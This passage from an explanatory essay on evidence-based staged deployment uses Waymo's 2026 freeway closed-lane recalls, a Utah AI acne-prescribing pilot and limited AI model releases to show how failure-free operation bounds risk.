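| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes |
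| June | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles | It updated their software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide |

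In the spring incidents, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update was meant to correct both faults and make cars slow down when they might be in one.

KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) dates the return to freeways to late July, a month later than Waymo's filing does. The earlier date may refer to driving without public riders, but the filing doesn't specify. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway service covered five areas by November.

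Sources also disagree about the last incident in the table. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November, which would be before the second software update. Rivers, of the car site CarScoops, gives 9 November, based on the recall documents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, also cites the recall notice for three entries a few days after the update. The later date therefore seems more likely, and it means the update didn't prevent the next incident.

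### What the gate missed

Waymo doesn't publish the results of its reviews, so an outsider can't tell whether it had no test for closed freeway lanes, had one that was too easy, or knew about the weakness and accepted it.

A large number of freeway miles would have been weak evidence in any case. If a car meets a closed lane once in 20,000 miles, a million freeway miles without an incident would include only about 50 closed lanes. By the rule of three, the cars could still be entering up to 6% of them.

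Crash statistics wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Its cars could repeatedly enter construction zones and keep an excellent crash record. This supports Favarò and colleagues' view that a developer should look at single events as well as overall rates.

The decisions to reopen the freeways look worse than the original decision to open them, because by then Waymo knew exactly what to test. In April, its condition for lifting the restrictions was to put mitigations in place, and in May it was to identify and address the causes. Both conditions required Waymo to finish some work, but neither stated a result the cars had to achieve. Neither the original June recall report nor its amended version includes a test result showing that the fix worked. Waymo may have had such results, but if so, they didn't predict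 what happened in October.

A quiet period after reopening would have been weak evidence too. The spring recall lists incidents on three dates in the first six months or so of public service, or about one every two months. If the fix had done nothing and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, the chance of two months without an incident would still be

$$e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

Waymo would have needed about six months without an incident to rule this out with 95% confidence. The first closed-lane incident in the November recall happened about two months after the late-July return.

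Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. It recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were illegally passing stopped buses. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Withdrawing from freeways worked better for Waymo than returning to them. In May, it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered construction lanes. It was slower in the autumn. Eight incidents over five weeks led it to update its software, but it did not halt freeway driving nationwide until California had acted. Halting is a reliable fallback because staying off freeways is much easier than recognising every closed lane.

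California's new condition looks more like an evidence gate. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Potter adds that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

"Reliably" still has to be defined as a maximum failure rate. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it could take the cars through 300 real or staged closures. If no car entered a closed lane, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. The closures would have to differ in layout, lighting and traffic, because sending seven cars past the same cones is little more than one test. Even 1% might be too high for a fleet that encounters closed lanes every day.

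### Confidence bootstrapping

Waymo's mileage caps reflect the common idea of using a new system a little at first, then more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this idea for automated vehicles under the name "confidence bootstrapping". Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise the method in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The developer limits exposure at first, then uses failure-free operation to calculate a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. As failure-free operation accumulates, the prediction improves and the developer can allow more driving.

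A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that a car never fails under certain conditions. If the assessor is wrong, the car fails on each trip with some unknown probability $q$. After $t$ trips without a failure, the chance that the next $n$ trips also go well is at least

$$\min_q \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-q)^{t+n}}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-q)^{t}}$$

The minimum means that the assessor assumes the worst value of $q$. Before the first trip, this is a car that always fails, so the risk could be as high as 10%. A car like that can't survive many trips, so after a clean record the worst case is a car that fails just rarely enough to have been lucky so far. The size of the next stage then makes a large difference:

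| Size of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure during it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of all the driving so far | 0.4% |
| As much as all the driving so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times all the driving so far | 7.3% |

Expanding slowly therefore lets the developer reduce the risk in each stage and gives it a chance to discover a problem while few people are exposed. The total risk across all stages can still reach the original 10%, because slow expansion doesn't repair a bad car. The first trips have the weakest support, which is a good reason to keep a specialist behind the wheel.

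The result depends heavily on the initial 90% confidence. An assessor who started at 50% would calculate much higher risks from the same clean record. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes justifying sufficiently strong prior confidence in an automated vehicle as an unsolved problem.

The calculation also assumes that $q$ stays the same, which is reasonable if Waymo adds more cars on the same streets. If it adds freeways, the failure rate there is unknown, and a clean record in the city may be almost no evidence about it. The number of relevant trips goes back to zero, and the possible risk goes back to 10%, or to whatever probability matches the assessor's doubt about freeways. An argument that freeways are no harder could keep some of the old evidence relevant, but Zhao and colleagues showed with their two cities how quickly doubt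 about such a claim increases the miles needed.

A software fix causes a similar problem because it creates a slightly different system. Waymo's June recall covered its fifth-generation driving system, and its November recall covered the fifth and sixth. The developer needs a similar argument that the new version is no worse before it counts clean driving from an earlier version as evidence.

The operating record also needs to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad give a hypothetical example of a safety monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", anywhere from none to four could be missed dangers. They find that even an assessor who tries to be cautious with such incomplete data can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

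Extra supervision makes the record harder to interpret. If a monitor brakes or a specialist takes the wheel and nothing bad happens, the car may have been about to crash or may have been fine. The developer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in a simulation. Counting only actual crashes would credit the system for avoiding crashes that the specialist prevented.

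### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that supervision loosens in steps. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

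The pilot starts with a narrow domain, and supervision is strictest at the beginning, when there is little evidence. By the rule of three, if the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the rate is probably below 0.6%.

The second stage adds much stronger evidence. If the AI made a serious mistake for one patient in 100, it would have a 37% chance of making no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of making none in 500. But between the 101st and the 500th patient, a mistake may reach the patient before the physician sees it.

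These bounds hold only for similar patients. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 500 will include about ten of them, and ten correct prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that group. Nolla could test the AI on many invented pregnant patients before it treats real ones.

The bounds also cover only errors that the reviewer can see. A physician who reads the AI's notes may not learn that the patient left out an allergy or that the rash wasn't acne. A physician who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may also look less carefully at the next one. Nolla could measure this by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and counting how many the physician catches. Follow-up calls to patients would help find errors that no reviewer could see during the review.

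If supervision loosens after the 100th patient regardless of what the physician finds, the first stage only delays the change. For the change to depend on the findings, Utah would have to set a maximum number of errors. Two errors in 100 would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 6%, and the physician should probably keep approving prescriptions in advance.

Success with creams would be a poor reason to add isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Adding it would be a different kind of step, with its own checks and its own first 100 patients. Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but renewals provide little evidence about new prescriptions because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

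### Limited releases of AI models

In 2026, AI companies also released some models to selected users first, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that Google's model was open only to selected users in late October. Limiting access doesn't by itself create an evidence gate, because a company may do it to test demand or because it lacks computing power. To create one, the company also has to state what would make it widen access.

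Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced some conditions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

| Measure | What ends it | Gate or delay |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse | A gate, if Anthropic defines "better" |
| No use of each new frontier model for capabilities research at first | 14 days | A delay |
| Later start to training the next model | At least six weeks, for work on security and alignment | Mostly a delay |

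The first measure is the most promising because it depends on a result. Anthropic could make it a proper gate by specifying which attacks the filters must stop and how long they must hold out against expert testers, much as Clymer and colleagues did in their example. Without a threshold, the company could decide that any improvement was enough once a competitor released a similar model.

A two-week delay can still be useful because it leaves enough time to run tests, and Anthropic could extend it if they went badly. But waiting adds no evidence by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so most of its value depends on how Anthropic uses the time.

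A limited release can also produce less evidence than it seems to, because the selected users are unusual. Security firms that have passed an eligibility check are good at finding technical faults, but their use of the model won't show how it treats a suicidal teenager. A low rate of misuse among them is also weak evidence about the general public, since the check was meant to keep attackers out.

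A general release also involves far more conversations than a limited one. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in a million ordinary conversations. A limited release with 100,000 such conversations would have about a 90% chance of producing no cases. A general release with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

For a consumer chatbot, a better second stage would be a random 1% of ordinary users. They would have roughly the same mix of ages, languages and problems as everyone else, so going from 1% to 5% would add more users of the same kind, and confidence bootstrapping would fit reasonably well. The company would still need separate tests for deliberate misuse, because attackers may wait until more people have access or until someone shares a technique that works.

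A company can widen the permitted context in steps only if it can stop. A provider that hosts its model can return to the previous version within hours. The developer of a model with downloadable weights can let selected testers use a hosted version first, but then has to treat publication as one large, irreversible step.

### What slow expansion costs

If a new system is safer than what people use now, every delay does some harm. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per five million freeway miles, and a pause moves ten million miles from Waymo's cars to human drivers. If the 95% figure holds on freeways, human drivers would have two serious crashes over those miles, compared with 0.1 for Waymo's cars.

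However, Waymo calculated that figure from all its driving without a human at the wheel. Public freeway service was less than a year old when the company published the figure, so it probably reflects mostly city streets. If Waymo's advantage on freeways were only 20%, the pause would lead to 0.4 extra crashes instead of 1.9. The risks also fall both on passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi, and on construction workers, who get little benefit from it and have no say in when the freeways reopen.

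Some of the harm from delaying a new AI model falls on people who could use it to protect others, such as security teams that need to find weaknesses before attackers do. Giving them early access reduces this harm, which is a good argument for staged release over withholding the model from everyone. The argument is weaker for features that mainly make a product more entertaining, because users lose very little from a few weeks of extra testing.

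Collecting evidence faster can often save developers more time than accepting less evidence. Waymo can set up closed lanes on a test track instead of waiting for its cars to encounter them. The developer of the Portuguese assistant can pay native speakers to test it with difficult questions before launch.

Stricter supervision in Utah would also add little work. If a physician needs five minutes per prescription, approving the next 400 patients' prescriptions in advance would take about 33 hours, and the physician has to review those decisions anyway. The main drawback would be that patients wait longer for a cream.
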